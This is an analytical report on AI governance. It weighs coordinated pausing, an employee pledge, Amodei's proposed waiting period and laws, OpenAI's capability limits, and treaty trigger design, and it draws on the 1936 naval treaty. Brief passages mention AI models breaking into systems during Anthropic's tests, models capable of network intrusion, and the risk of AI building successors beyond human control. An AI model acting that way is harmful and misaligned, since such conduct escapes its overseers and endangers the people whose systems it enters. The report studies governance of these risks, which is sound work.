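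David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI don't need to make a pause conditional on their rivals. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argues that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down whenever they like and should "stop pretending" that they need permission. He adds that slowing down would be good business, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to huge lawsuits.

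If Sacks is right about the duopoly, a joint pause needs only two participants, which makes it much easier to arrange and verify. Pausing alone would also do a company less harm than the companies claim, if he is right about lawsuits and customers. But each company may still gain by continuing while the other stops. Sacks advises them to "agree not to build" superintelligence, but antitrust law may forbid that sort of agreement between competitors.

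### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI had worked out a more detailed scheme three years earlier. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), they supply two things that Anthropic's offer lacks, a trigger and a rule for resuming. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering software flaws or developing biological weapons.
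2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to any that customers already use, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use. The others take similar measures where appropriate.
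5. The developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

Suppose developer A's new model fails a safety test because it can break into computer networks. A stops training it. B and C are training models of about the same size on similar data, so they stop too, even if their own models have not failed the test, because the ability that emerged in A's model will probably soon emerge in theirs. D, which is training a small model to read X-rays, continues.

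Amodei reasons similarly about the attack on Hugging Face. He writes that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Under coordinated pausing, the incident might have obliged Anthropic and Google to stop work on similar models until someone explained it. In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training that summer on their own terms.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has the power to make a developer stop:

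| Version | Why a developer would pause | Who checks | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody formally; whistleblowers may speak up | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers, with penalties | The developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
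| Required pausing | The law | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

They regard the voluntary version as a stopgap. It is the easiest to start, but developers may prefer money and prestige to public approval, and those whose models have not failed will probably want to resume first. A contract is stronger, but they doubt that developers would sign one, and a developer that did could still pay the penalty and carry on. As a first step, they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, should require its members to commit to pausing.

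Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor was close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. Every company would face the same tests, and rivals would not need to share secrets or discuss their plans with each other, which may also reduce the antitrust problem. However, a single mistake by the auditor could cost several companies billions of dollars. In the long run, Alaga and Schuett want the law to require pausing, because only then does a democratically legitimate body take part in the decision.

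When developers share alarms, one false alarm can stop all of them. Suppose five developers each test two models a year, and a safe model has a 5 percent chance of failing by accident. A developer that responds only to its own tests has about a 10 percent chance of a needless pause in a year. If all five respond to every failure, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Sharing also helps catch real dangers. If three similar models share a dangerous capability and each test has a 60 percent chance of detecting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent, as long as the tests' errors are independent. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold so that pauses are rare, but they admit that they cannot say where to set it. They also leave open what makes two models "similar", and a developer that wanted to avoid a pause would dispute the definition.

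Someone could also trigger a pause dishonestly. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading developer might do this to delay its competitors, or a lagging one to catch up. The second danger seems greater, because a leader that raises a false alarm has to stop too, while a laggard whose model is too weak to count as similar can keep going. Open testing and whistleblower protection would make either trick riskier, since several teams would probably have to know about it.

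Capabilities may also jump when a pause on large training runs ends, if researchers have kept finding better training methods in the meantime. Alaga and Schuett therefore want the restrictions to slow both model releases and capabilities research, although some safety techniques also make models more capable.

All of this is untested, and Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that the benefits they expect are plausible rather than supported by evidence. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93 percent thought that companies building AGI should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the survey did not settle who would stop first or what should happen if someone refused.

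### A pledge for employees

Employees could also pause together, with or without their employers' consent. Under a threshold pledge proposed in May 2026, researchers would promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months, but only once enough people at every leading company had made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal lists seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

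Suppose the pledge takes effect when 100 people at each of the seven have signed, and that stopping would cost each signatory $50,000 in lost pay and career damage. The first person to sign can keep working as before, because 699 signatures are still missing. If she thinks the pledge has a 2 percent chance of taking effect, signing costs her $1,000 on average, compared with $50,000 for walking out alone. If she does have to stop, at least 699 others will stop with her.

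Later signatures cost more because the pledge is closer to taking effect. The last one needed costs the full $50,000, but it also triggers the whole stoppage. For early signatories, the larger danger may be that their employer finds out. The organisers would therefore publish only the number of signatures at each company, with the companies' names hidden. They would still have to confirm that everyone who signed worked there, which is hard without collecting information that could expose the signatories.

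The requirement that protects signatories also makes the pledge easy to block. If 500 people sign at each of six companies but only 99 sign at the seventh, the pledge doesn't take effect, even though more than 3,000 people are willing to stop. If each company has an 80 percent chance of reaching 100 signatures, independently of the others, the chance that all seven do is 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent. For a 50 percent overall chance, each company would need about a 91 percent chance. Success at one company may well encourage people at others to sign, which would improve these odds, but a single employer could still block the pledge by forbidding its staff to sign. Employees of Chinese companies might also attract their government's attention by signing, and foreign staff in the United States could lose their visas along with their jobs.

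Nothing would force signatories to keep the pledge once it took effect, and it would be hard to tell whether a researcher who stayed on was working only on safety. A walkout may also achieve less each year. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Favaro and Clark, although people still chose most of the goals. As AI systems get better at choosing goals, a company will lose less when its researchers leave.

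### Those who stay outside

A pledge can get around a holdout by not requiring every company to take part. If it took effect when any five of the seven companies reached the threshold, the 80 percent chance for each would give an overall chance of about 85 percent, compared with 21 percent if all seven were required. But the staff of up to two companies would then keep working while the others stopped. A joint pause between companies has the same difficulty, because each added participant is another that can refuse, while any company left out may gain from the others' restraint.

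How much outsiders gain from a pause depends on how far behind they are. If the participants are five months ahead of the nearest outsider and it keeps up its pace, a three-month pause leaves them two months ahead, and a six-month pause leaves them one month behind. But the outsider may slow down if it has been learning from the leaders' research and released models. If it progresses only half as fast without them, even a six-month pause leaves the participants two months ahead. This supports Alaga and Schuett's rule that developers should stop publishing related research and restrict access to similar models while they pause.

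In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought people exaggerated the danger of China catching up. They expected pauses to be short, American export controls to limit China's supply of advanced chips, and Chinese companies to have less incentive to build frontier language models for fear of their government's reaction. The last reason now looks weak, and Amodei treats keeping China behind as a condition of any slowdown. The other two are still somewhat persuasive for a pause of weeks, but much less so for the year or two he hopes to gain.

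Which companies participate therefore matters more than how many do. A three-month pause loses little by leaving out two companies that are a year behind, but leaving out the leader defeats its purpose. Anthropic's phrase "at or near the frontier" suggests choosing participants this way, but Sacks counts two companies there and the employees' pledge covers seven. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei now considers self-regulation insufficient because a single company that does not comply could endanger the public.

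Participants could protect themselves by agreeing to resume if an outsider came within, say, two months of catching up with them. They would then need to know how close the outsider was, and a company that had promised nothing would have no reason to let them check.

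## Limits set by government, and the case against any pause

A government can inspect a company that has promised nothing and hold every company in its territory to the same limit. Amodei wants laws for this reason, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his warning about "the defection of one company".

In June 2026, Anthropic's CEO asked for a law on releasing frontier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The models would go through rigorous testing, like cars, aircraft and drugs, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that failed. In his second essay on pacing, published on November 30, he also wants the government to be able to stop training and internal use, since an unreleased model can still help build its successor.

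### Amodei's five principles

Amodei calls his proposal an early outline of possible legislation. It would cover companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would require | Could it stop work? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as for release; disclosure of serious incidents | No |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or organisations they license, covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks | Yes: release, training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable |
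| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access to safety practices and risk controls | No |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones | Yes, but only that use of the model |
| Pacing the frontier | Safety and security standards that rise with a model's capabilities | Yes: training or deployment, if the model falls short |

None of these duties depends on what a rival does, and a company would no longer be the only judge of whether it had met them. Amodei wants officials to follow a well-defined process when they block a model, so that they cannot make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

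He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that obeyed the federal rules would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points, but adds that liability is not enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned.

### The waiting period

The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end are routine jobs that AI companies have used models to do for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, a future model could build its successor without human intervention or understanding, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt.

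He would separate the two with a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, nobody could use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Mynavi News explains that human researchers would have that time to study the new model.

A 90-day wait doesn't delay the next model by 90 days, because researchers can keep working with the old one. If the new model would let them work *s* times as fast, then in a wait of *W* days they do what would have taken *W*/*s* days with its help. The wait therefore costs them *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days, as long as the next model isn't finished before the wait ends:

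| How much the new model speeds up research | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait delays progress only a little while each model is slightly more useful than the last, but by almost its full length when a new model transforms research. That makes it a sensible speed limit, since Amodei fears the second case. Even if AI made all other work instantaneous, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year in which each model helped build the next, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait.

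The words "significantly greater" could let a company avoid the wait by releasing a series of small upgrades, none of them large enough to trigger it. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, rather than with the one immediately before it.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. The 14-day promise doesn't depend on rivals. Amodei has not promised the longer wait of 60 to 90 days without a law, so the difference between the two periods gives a rough idea of how much of his restraint depends on rivals.

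The trial has an exemption that lets Anthropic use a new model for security and safety research during the 14 days, once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. This is reasonable, because keeping the best available tool from the people who repair a company's defences could make everyone less safe. The exemption could also cover a lot of work. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems while it delayed its next pretraining run.

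But the exemption makes the rule harder to check. An inspector could confirm fairly easily that nobody had used a model at all, but now has to judge what each project was for, and some projects have two purposes. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves safety, and it may also make the model better at research.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They propose two principles for standards that all developers would share:

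- There should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits can rise as safety techniques improve and as human abilities grow.
- A developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each of a series of capability thresholds.

Altman and Brockman suggest setting the thresholds with a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. They want the requirements at the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what models do, since this has become harder as models have improved.

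Altman and Brockman's first principle goes further than anything in Amodei's outline. Amodei would hold back a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities, while they would keep some limit even on perfectly aligned AI, because something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control.

However, they don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They want developers to work together on the standards and society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't ask for a law. In an accompanying post, Altman called the proposal a high-level idea and wrote that "the details will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence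 Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI left the same gap in an earlier statement, *Governance of superintelligence*. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote there that people around the world should democratically decide on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

Altman and Brockman address the problem of a company that takes more care than its rivals. They write that OpenAI increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They propose holding rivals to the same standard. The relaxation clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would instead let the careful company do less. Altman and Brockman do not mention that clause, which remains OpenAI's only written rule for dealing with a careless rival until shared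 standards exist.

They also write that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence altogether than let it take control of the future away from humans. They think every frontier developer should be willing to make this commitment. The commitment doesn't depend on rivals, but it has no threshold, so nobody could show that OpenAI had broken it until it was too late to matter.

### How a law removes the rival condition

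In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this report, each developer gains one point by continuing, whatever the other does. A fine worth more than one point therefore makes pausing the better choice. Neither developer then needs to trust the other or know what it is doing, and only the regulator has to check for violations. If the regulator catches half of them, the fine must be worth more than two points.

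Companies worth a trillion dollars or more may gain more from winning the race than they would lose to any fine a court would impose. The power to block a training run is therefore likely to matter more than the size of the fine.

Several bills are already before Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would leave most of the checking to private organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. They would judge whether the largest developers' safety frameworks are adequate, including for models used only inside the company. The government could impose emergency restrictions if a catastrophe was imminent, which is a much narrower trigger than Amodei's "unacceptable risk". Representative Josh Gottheimer wants a government agency to review the most advanced models itself.

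Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their Senate leader's spokesperson has called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

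Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, sees Anthropic's own lobbying as another obstacle. He calls Amodei's essay very good, but says the company has so far supported only one federal bill. That bill was an industry draft from October that would override some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles into law a top priority. Bullock proposes to write the strong bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic publicly supports it. This is a good test, because the company would give up far more by lobbying for a binding law than by publishing an essay.

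### Why the condition returns between states

An American law doesn't bind a developer in Shanghai, so Congress faces the same choice that Anthropic and OpenAI faced without a law. It can restrain American companies whatever China does, or only if China restrains its own.

Amodei's solution is still to slow China down without its consent. Besides export controls and tighter security, he now wants to cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres and crack down on distillation, which means training a model to imitate another's answers. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and release two generations of models a year, each doubling the speed of research. A 90-day wait would then set them back about three months a year. The lead would disappear in three years if Chinese developers kept their pace, but would stay at nine months if these controls also set them back three months a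 year.

Export controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. Amodei wants to maintain them while coordinating with China on safety, but a government that sees the controls as an attempt to keep it permanently behind has less reason to accept limits on what it can still build.

A treaty would replace this contest with mutual restraint. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* interprets Anthropic's June essay as a call for multilateral AI arms control. In any such treaty, the condition about rivals would move into two clauses, one on when the treaty enters into force and one on how a state may leave.

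Nuclear treaties show how much these clauses matter. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it. It is still not in force, and the United States and China are among the holdouts. Like the employees' pledge that needs every company, it protects those who join from acting alone but lets any one of the 44 block it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by only three named governments and 40 others, and has been in force since 1970. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council, but it judges those reasons itself, much as a company does under a relaxation clause.

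Three months' notice would be short for AI. A state that had quietly prepared a large training run could give notice, start the run on the day its withdrawal took effect, and be well ahead before the others reassembled their teams.

Two proposed AI treaties differ in what triggers their limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China, whose members would cap the scale of AI training and verify the cap by tracking chips. The cap would apply from the start, so the main condition is that both leading powers join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would undergo audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The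 pause would therefore depend on the assessed risk, and rivals' behaviour would matter only when a state decided whether to join or leave.

The United States and China are a long way from either. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue simply an AI dialogue. Amodei applauds the reporting channel. It could give each side early evidence about the other's accidents, but neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what anyone may train.

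### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejects a slowdown largely because of China. He has argued that China could catch up and that strict rules would slow American progress, and he has played down broader worries about AI, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

The strongest version of this argument is about verification. American companies publish risk reports, face lawsuits and have employees who talk to journalists, so a limit on them would probably hold. It would be much harder to be sure that China was keeping its promise. A treaty between the two countries might then restrain only one of them, and the one that cheated might gain a lasting military advantage from the technology.

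The argument is much stronger against a long pause than against a waiting period. A year's halt could use up the whole American lead, while a 14-day wait would use up a few days per model generation. The argument's supporters should worry less if independent tests showed Chinese developers falling further behind under export controls, or if China let inspectors into its data centres. A Chinese model that matched the best American one during a slowdown would greatly strengthen their case.

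Others oppose delay because they believe it would harm patients and workers. An April opinion piece, Colorado Politics' *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress’s court* (2026), credits AI with compressing years of drug discovery into months and helping doctors detect cancer earlier. It urges Congress to resist "broad, fear-driven regulation" and to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. It also accepts stronger testing and security for the most advanced models, so it objects to rules that treat every model as equally risky. A rule about uses would miss accidents like the break-ins that Anthropic discovered this summer, which happened during the company's own tests rather than during customer use.

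In his September essay, Amodei himself describes how a pause could harm people. He recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean roughly six million preventable deaths, a terrible loss if the delay achieved nothing. But with about eight billion people alive, a delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, or about one in 1,300, would save more lives than were lost to it. The dispute therefore depends mostly on whether delay makes AI safer at all. Opponents of a pause would have good reason to reconsider if evaluators kept finding serious faults in new models during waiting periods, and supporters would if evaluators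 found almost none.

Some critics worry mainly about who can afford to comply with the rules. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, amuse on X warns that if only three firms qualified to inspect models and every appointment took nine months, the shortage would have the same effect as a ban. The FRONTIER Act applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which spares small companies at first. But the objection would also apply to Amodei's second principle if the government licensed too few testers.

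### The case that pacing is far too weak

Olle Häggström finds 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes that AI will pass the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it after six more generations, and that all progress halts during each wait. The trial would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. This estimate is deliberately generous. If each new model doubled the speed of research and work continued with the old one during the wait, the delay would be only 42 days. Under Häggström's assumptions, Amodei's legal wait would delay that point by 360 to 540 days.

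Häggström's deeper objection is to making the longer wait depend on competitors. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, unconditionally. He supports what participants in a recent debate call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin defended against the essay *Against SURA*. The campaign group PauseAI focuses on governments and wants an international halt to training the most powerful general systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control.

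Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". He is right about the waiting period, which would still allow four large jumps a year. But Amodei would also let the government block any model that posed an unacceptable risk or lacked adequate safeguards, and a determined regulator could use that power to stop the acceleration.

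Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, doubt that government could make good use of the power to approve AI models. They argue that judging models one at a time will fail because nobody knows how to determine a model's potential dangers reliably. Companies could then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

How serious this is depends on what the law requires when tests are inconclusive. Under Amodei's second principle, the government may block a model that presents an unacceptable risk. If officials have to prove the risk, a company with inconclusive tests can continue. Under Altman and Brockman's wording, the developer would have to demonstrate its safeguards first, so a company with the same results would have to stop. Anthropic's biology tests had already become inconclusive by early 2026, so a law that left the burden of proof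 with the government would often fail in the way Westover and Sheffield predict.

They would have reason to reconsider if evaluators predicted dangerous behaviour in new models before it appeared, and were right several times in a row. Yoon's objection would weaken if AI progress stopped accelerating once a waiting period was in force. Häggström's principle is moral, but his conclusion that Anthropic should stop alone also depends on what other companies would do. If a more reckless company would reach the same point just as soon, Anthropic's stopping would delay nothing unless its warning persuaded others to stop too.

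## Writing a trigger that can be judged

A commitment that depends on a rival works only if someone can establish a fact about that rival. Whether it restrains anyone depends on how its drafters describe that fact, how much proof they require, and what they want to happen while the proof is incomplete.

### Events and judgements

A trigger can name an event, such as "a competitor releases a model that scores above 80 percent on this public test", or call for a judgement, such as "a competitor is behaving recklessly". Two honest people will nearly always agree about the test score, but they may argue for months about recklessness. A developer that wants to escape its promise can use that disagreement as an excuse.

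Even a precise trigger may be impossible to judge if outsiders can't see the event. "A competitor starts a training run of more than 10²⁷ calculations" leaves little room for interpretation, but if the competitor says nothing about its training, nobody else can be sure whether the run has started. Drafters therefore have to consider whether anyone could detect the event, as well as whether the wording is clear.

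Precise, public events have a different weakness, because they are usually proxies for the actual danger. If the trigger is a score above 80 percent on a test, a rival could release a dangerous model that scores 79, or a harmless one that scores 81 because its makers trained it on similar questions. A person using judgement could allow for both cases. One compromise is to use the event to start an inquiry and have an assessor decide the outcome. For example, once a rival's model passes 80 percent, the assessor might have 30 days to decide whether its safeguards are adequate. The developer then can't choose when to raise the question, and the assessor can disregard a misleading score.

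The standard of proof needs to be defined just as carefully. Anthropic's clauses require "clear evidence" or "strong evidence" about competitors, but they don't specify a probability or list acceptable sources for either phrase.

### All rivals or enough of them

Suppose a developer promises to pause if all five of its rivals do, and all five have paused. An assessor can verify each pause with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance of verifying all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so about two times in three the developer has no duty to pause even though all its rivals have.

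Other rules would make the promise operate more often:

| What the assessor must verify | Chance of success if all five have paused |
|---|---|
| All five rivals | 33% |
| At least four | 74% |
| At least three | 94% |
| The two closest rivals, and at least two of the other three | 57% |

Requiring verification of at least four rivals more than doubles the chance of success, but the unverified company might be the one in the lead. Requiring it for only the two closest rivals avoids that risk and still works more often than requiring it for all five. Better checking also helps, but the assessor would need about a 98 percent chance of verifying each rival for the "all five" rule to work nine times in ten. The chances would be better if success with one rival made success with the others more likely, for example because one method of checking worked at every company or at none.

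A clause that frees a developer when *any* rival misbehaves has the opposite problem, because each extra rival adds a chance of a false accusation.

### How much an alarm proves

Suppose 10 percent of rival companies cheat on a pause, and a monitoring system raises an alarm for 80 percent of the companies that cheat and 10 percent of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 companies, 100 cheat and 900 are honest. The system raises 80 alarms about cheaters and 90 about honest companies, so a company that sets off an alarm has only a 47 percent chance (80 out of 170) of having cheated.

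The clause could also require a second alarm, from an equally good source whose mistakes are independent of the first. Of the 80 cheats and 90 honest companies that set off the first alarm, 64 cheats and 9 honest companies would also set off the second. A company that sets off both therefore has a 64 in 73 chance of being a cheat, or about 88 percent. But 36 of the 100 cheats would now escape, compared with 20 when one alarm was enough.

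It is hard to make two sources independent. If a burst of ordinary customer work looks like training in both, the second alarm adds almost no evidence that training is under way.

The likelihood of a breach after an alarm also depends on how common cheating is. An adjudicator who thinks that 30 percent of rivals cheat will conclude from one alarm that there is a 77 percent chance of a breach, while a colleague who thinks 10 percent cheat will put the chance at 47 percent. They would disagree about whether a breach was more likely than not, even though they saw the same evidence and neither made a mistake. A clause can avoid this by specifying the evidence required, such as "two alarms from different sources on the attached list", instead of a degree of belief.

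False alarms accumulate during a long pause. Monthly checks on five honest rivals come to 60 checks a year. A false accusation within the year is almost certain if one alarm is enough to accuse a company, and still about 45 percent likely if the clause requires two. A year-long pause is more likely to last if an alarm leads to questions first and ends the pause only if the answers are unsatisfactory.

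### When the evidence is inconclusive

Suppose the adjudicator must be at least 80 percent sure before treating anything as shown. After a single alarm, with a 47 percent chance of cheating, the adjudicator can show neither that the rival has broken the pause nor that it has kept it. The default rule then decides the matter:

| Evidence about the rival | Chance that it is cheating | Bound unless breach is shown | Bound only if compliance is shown |
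|---|---|---|---|
| One check, no alarm | 2% | Pause continues | Pause continues |
| One check, one alarm | 47% | Pause continues | Pause ends |
| Two checks, two alarms | 88% | Pause ends | Pause ends |
| Rival refuses all checks | Unclear | Pause continues | Pause ends |

If the developer is bound unless someone shows that a rival has broken the pause, the rival can train in secret while the developer keeps its word. A developer that is bound only while someone shows that the rival is complying can free itself by not looking very hard for the evidence. But this second rule gives an honest rival that wants the pause to last a reason to cooperate with inspectors.

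The better default depends on which mistake is worse. If staying bound while a rival cheats is twice as bad as ending a pause that everyone was keeping, the developer should end the pause once it thinks cheating is more than one-third likely, so a single alarm is enough. If ending such a pause is twice as bad, perhaps because it took years to negotiate, the developer should wait until it thinks cheating is more than two-thirds likely.

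A clause can also change its default over time. It might keep the developer bound for 30 days while an adjudicator asks the rival for an explanation. After that, a refusal to answer would count against the rival. Britain and the United States did something similar in 1938, when they suspected Japan of building oversized battleships.

### The battleship limits of 1936

In March 1936, Britain, France and the United States signed a treaty in London that limited the size and armament of their warships. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reproduces the full text. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 14 inches. The drafters left little room for argument about these numbers, even defining a ton as 2,240 pounds. Japan, one of the world's largest naval powers, did not sign.

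The drafters gave the gun limit an automatic trigger. If any state that had signed the Washington treaty of 1922 failed to accept the 14-inch limit by April 1, 1937, the limit would rise to 16 inches. Japan, one of those states, declined on March 27, as Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1937).

This trigger was easy to judge because nobody had to find out what guns Japan was making. Japan's silence would have raised the limit just as its refusal did, and only its agreement could have prevented the increase. The weakness of such a trigger is that it tests only whether a rival will make a promise. Japan could have agreed to the limit and then broken it.

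Article 25, known as the escalator clause, let each party exceed the treaty's limits if a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship over them. Each party could go as far over the limits as it thought its security required. A party planning to do so first had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why. The parties would then consult and try to keep the departures to a minimum. Three months after the first notice, every party could go ahead, subject to any agreement reached in the meantime.

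The trigger was precise, but Japan kept its shipbuilding secret. On February 5, 1938, the three governments asked Japan about persistent reports that it was building oversized ships or intended to. ibiblio's chronology *EVENTS LEADING UP TO WORLD WAR II* quotes their warning that without explicit assurances the reports "must be deemed to be authentic". Japan refused a week later, eight days before the deadline according to Time, arguing that sharing information would do little for disarmament without limits on the total size of fleets.

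Britain still gave Japan a chance to answer. Around the start of March, the Japanese ambassador in London asked what assurances would be enough. The American chargé d'affaires there, Johnson, in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, reported the Foreign Office's tentative reply:

- Japan would have to state that it had not built any ships over the limits, was not building any, and had no present intention of doing so while the treaty lasted.
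- It would have to give the maximum tonnage and gun size for each type of ship.
- It would have to give due warning if it later changed its plans.

In return, Japan could receive similar information, and nobody would have to publish the figures. The British would only need to tell Parliament that the assurances were satisfactory. These terms would have let Japan end the dispute without making its plans public, but they still depended on Japan telling the truth.

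According to Johnson, the French government could not establish with certainty that Japan was building such ships. In a telegram of March 8, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), Cordell Hull, the American Secretary of State, wrote that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that any country outside the treaty had exceeded the limits, and that using Article 25 was therefore "open to serious objection". But he believed that Japan's refusal to provide information had itself affected American security.

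Another clause in the treaty, Article 26, covered changes of circumstance that threatened a party's security. Its trigger was much looser, and the party's own opinion was enough to show that it had been met. The drafters matched this weaker trigger with a smaller release, which let a party change its building programme for the year but not exceed the limits on size and guns. Britain and the United States wanted bigger ships, so they needed Article 25.

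They invoked it at the start of April. *NAVAL FORCE*, a newspaper report in the National Library of New Zealand's online Papers Past collection, summarises the British note. Since Japan would not give assurances that the reports were false, Britain had "no alternative but to regard them as being substantially correct". The American note was similar, though Hull had admitted less than a month earlier that the evidence was not completely convincing. France had the same evidence and the same treaty, but it cared about different rivals and decided not to use the clause unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons.

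Britain and the United States had guessed correctly. Japan had started building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, the previous November. If the two countries had waited for proof, they would have remained bound while Japan built a ship far over the limits.

Their reasoning was still risky. The Spectator's *Japan and Bigger Battleships* warned at the time that if Britain and the United States assumed the worst and built larger ships, Japan would have to do the same, whether or not it had meant to. The article also pointed out that Japan was within its rights, since the treaty did not bind it. Japan may also have had an innocent reason for secrecy. Papers Past reports that Japanese naval circles thought a country with a weaker navy could not do without it.

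### What the notice period achieved

Hull had told his embassy in March that the United States wanted no upper limit on the size of its battleships or their guns. After three months of talks, it accepted limits on both. On June 30 the three governments signed a protocol that raised the size limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Britain had wanted a lower tonnage, but the First Lord of the Admiralty told the Commons that 45,000 was the lowest on which they could agree (Hansard, 1938). He added that Britain would not, for the present, build any battleship over 40,000 tons, and that he hoped other European powers would do the same.

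A party can therefore invoke a clause without abandoning all restraint. The protocol raised the limit by 29 percent, and Britain used only half of the increase. Germany signed similar terms with Britain on the same day, and the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) records that Italy joined in December. Without the duty to consult, each navy would have had to guess the size of the others' next ships.

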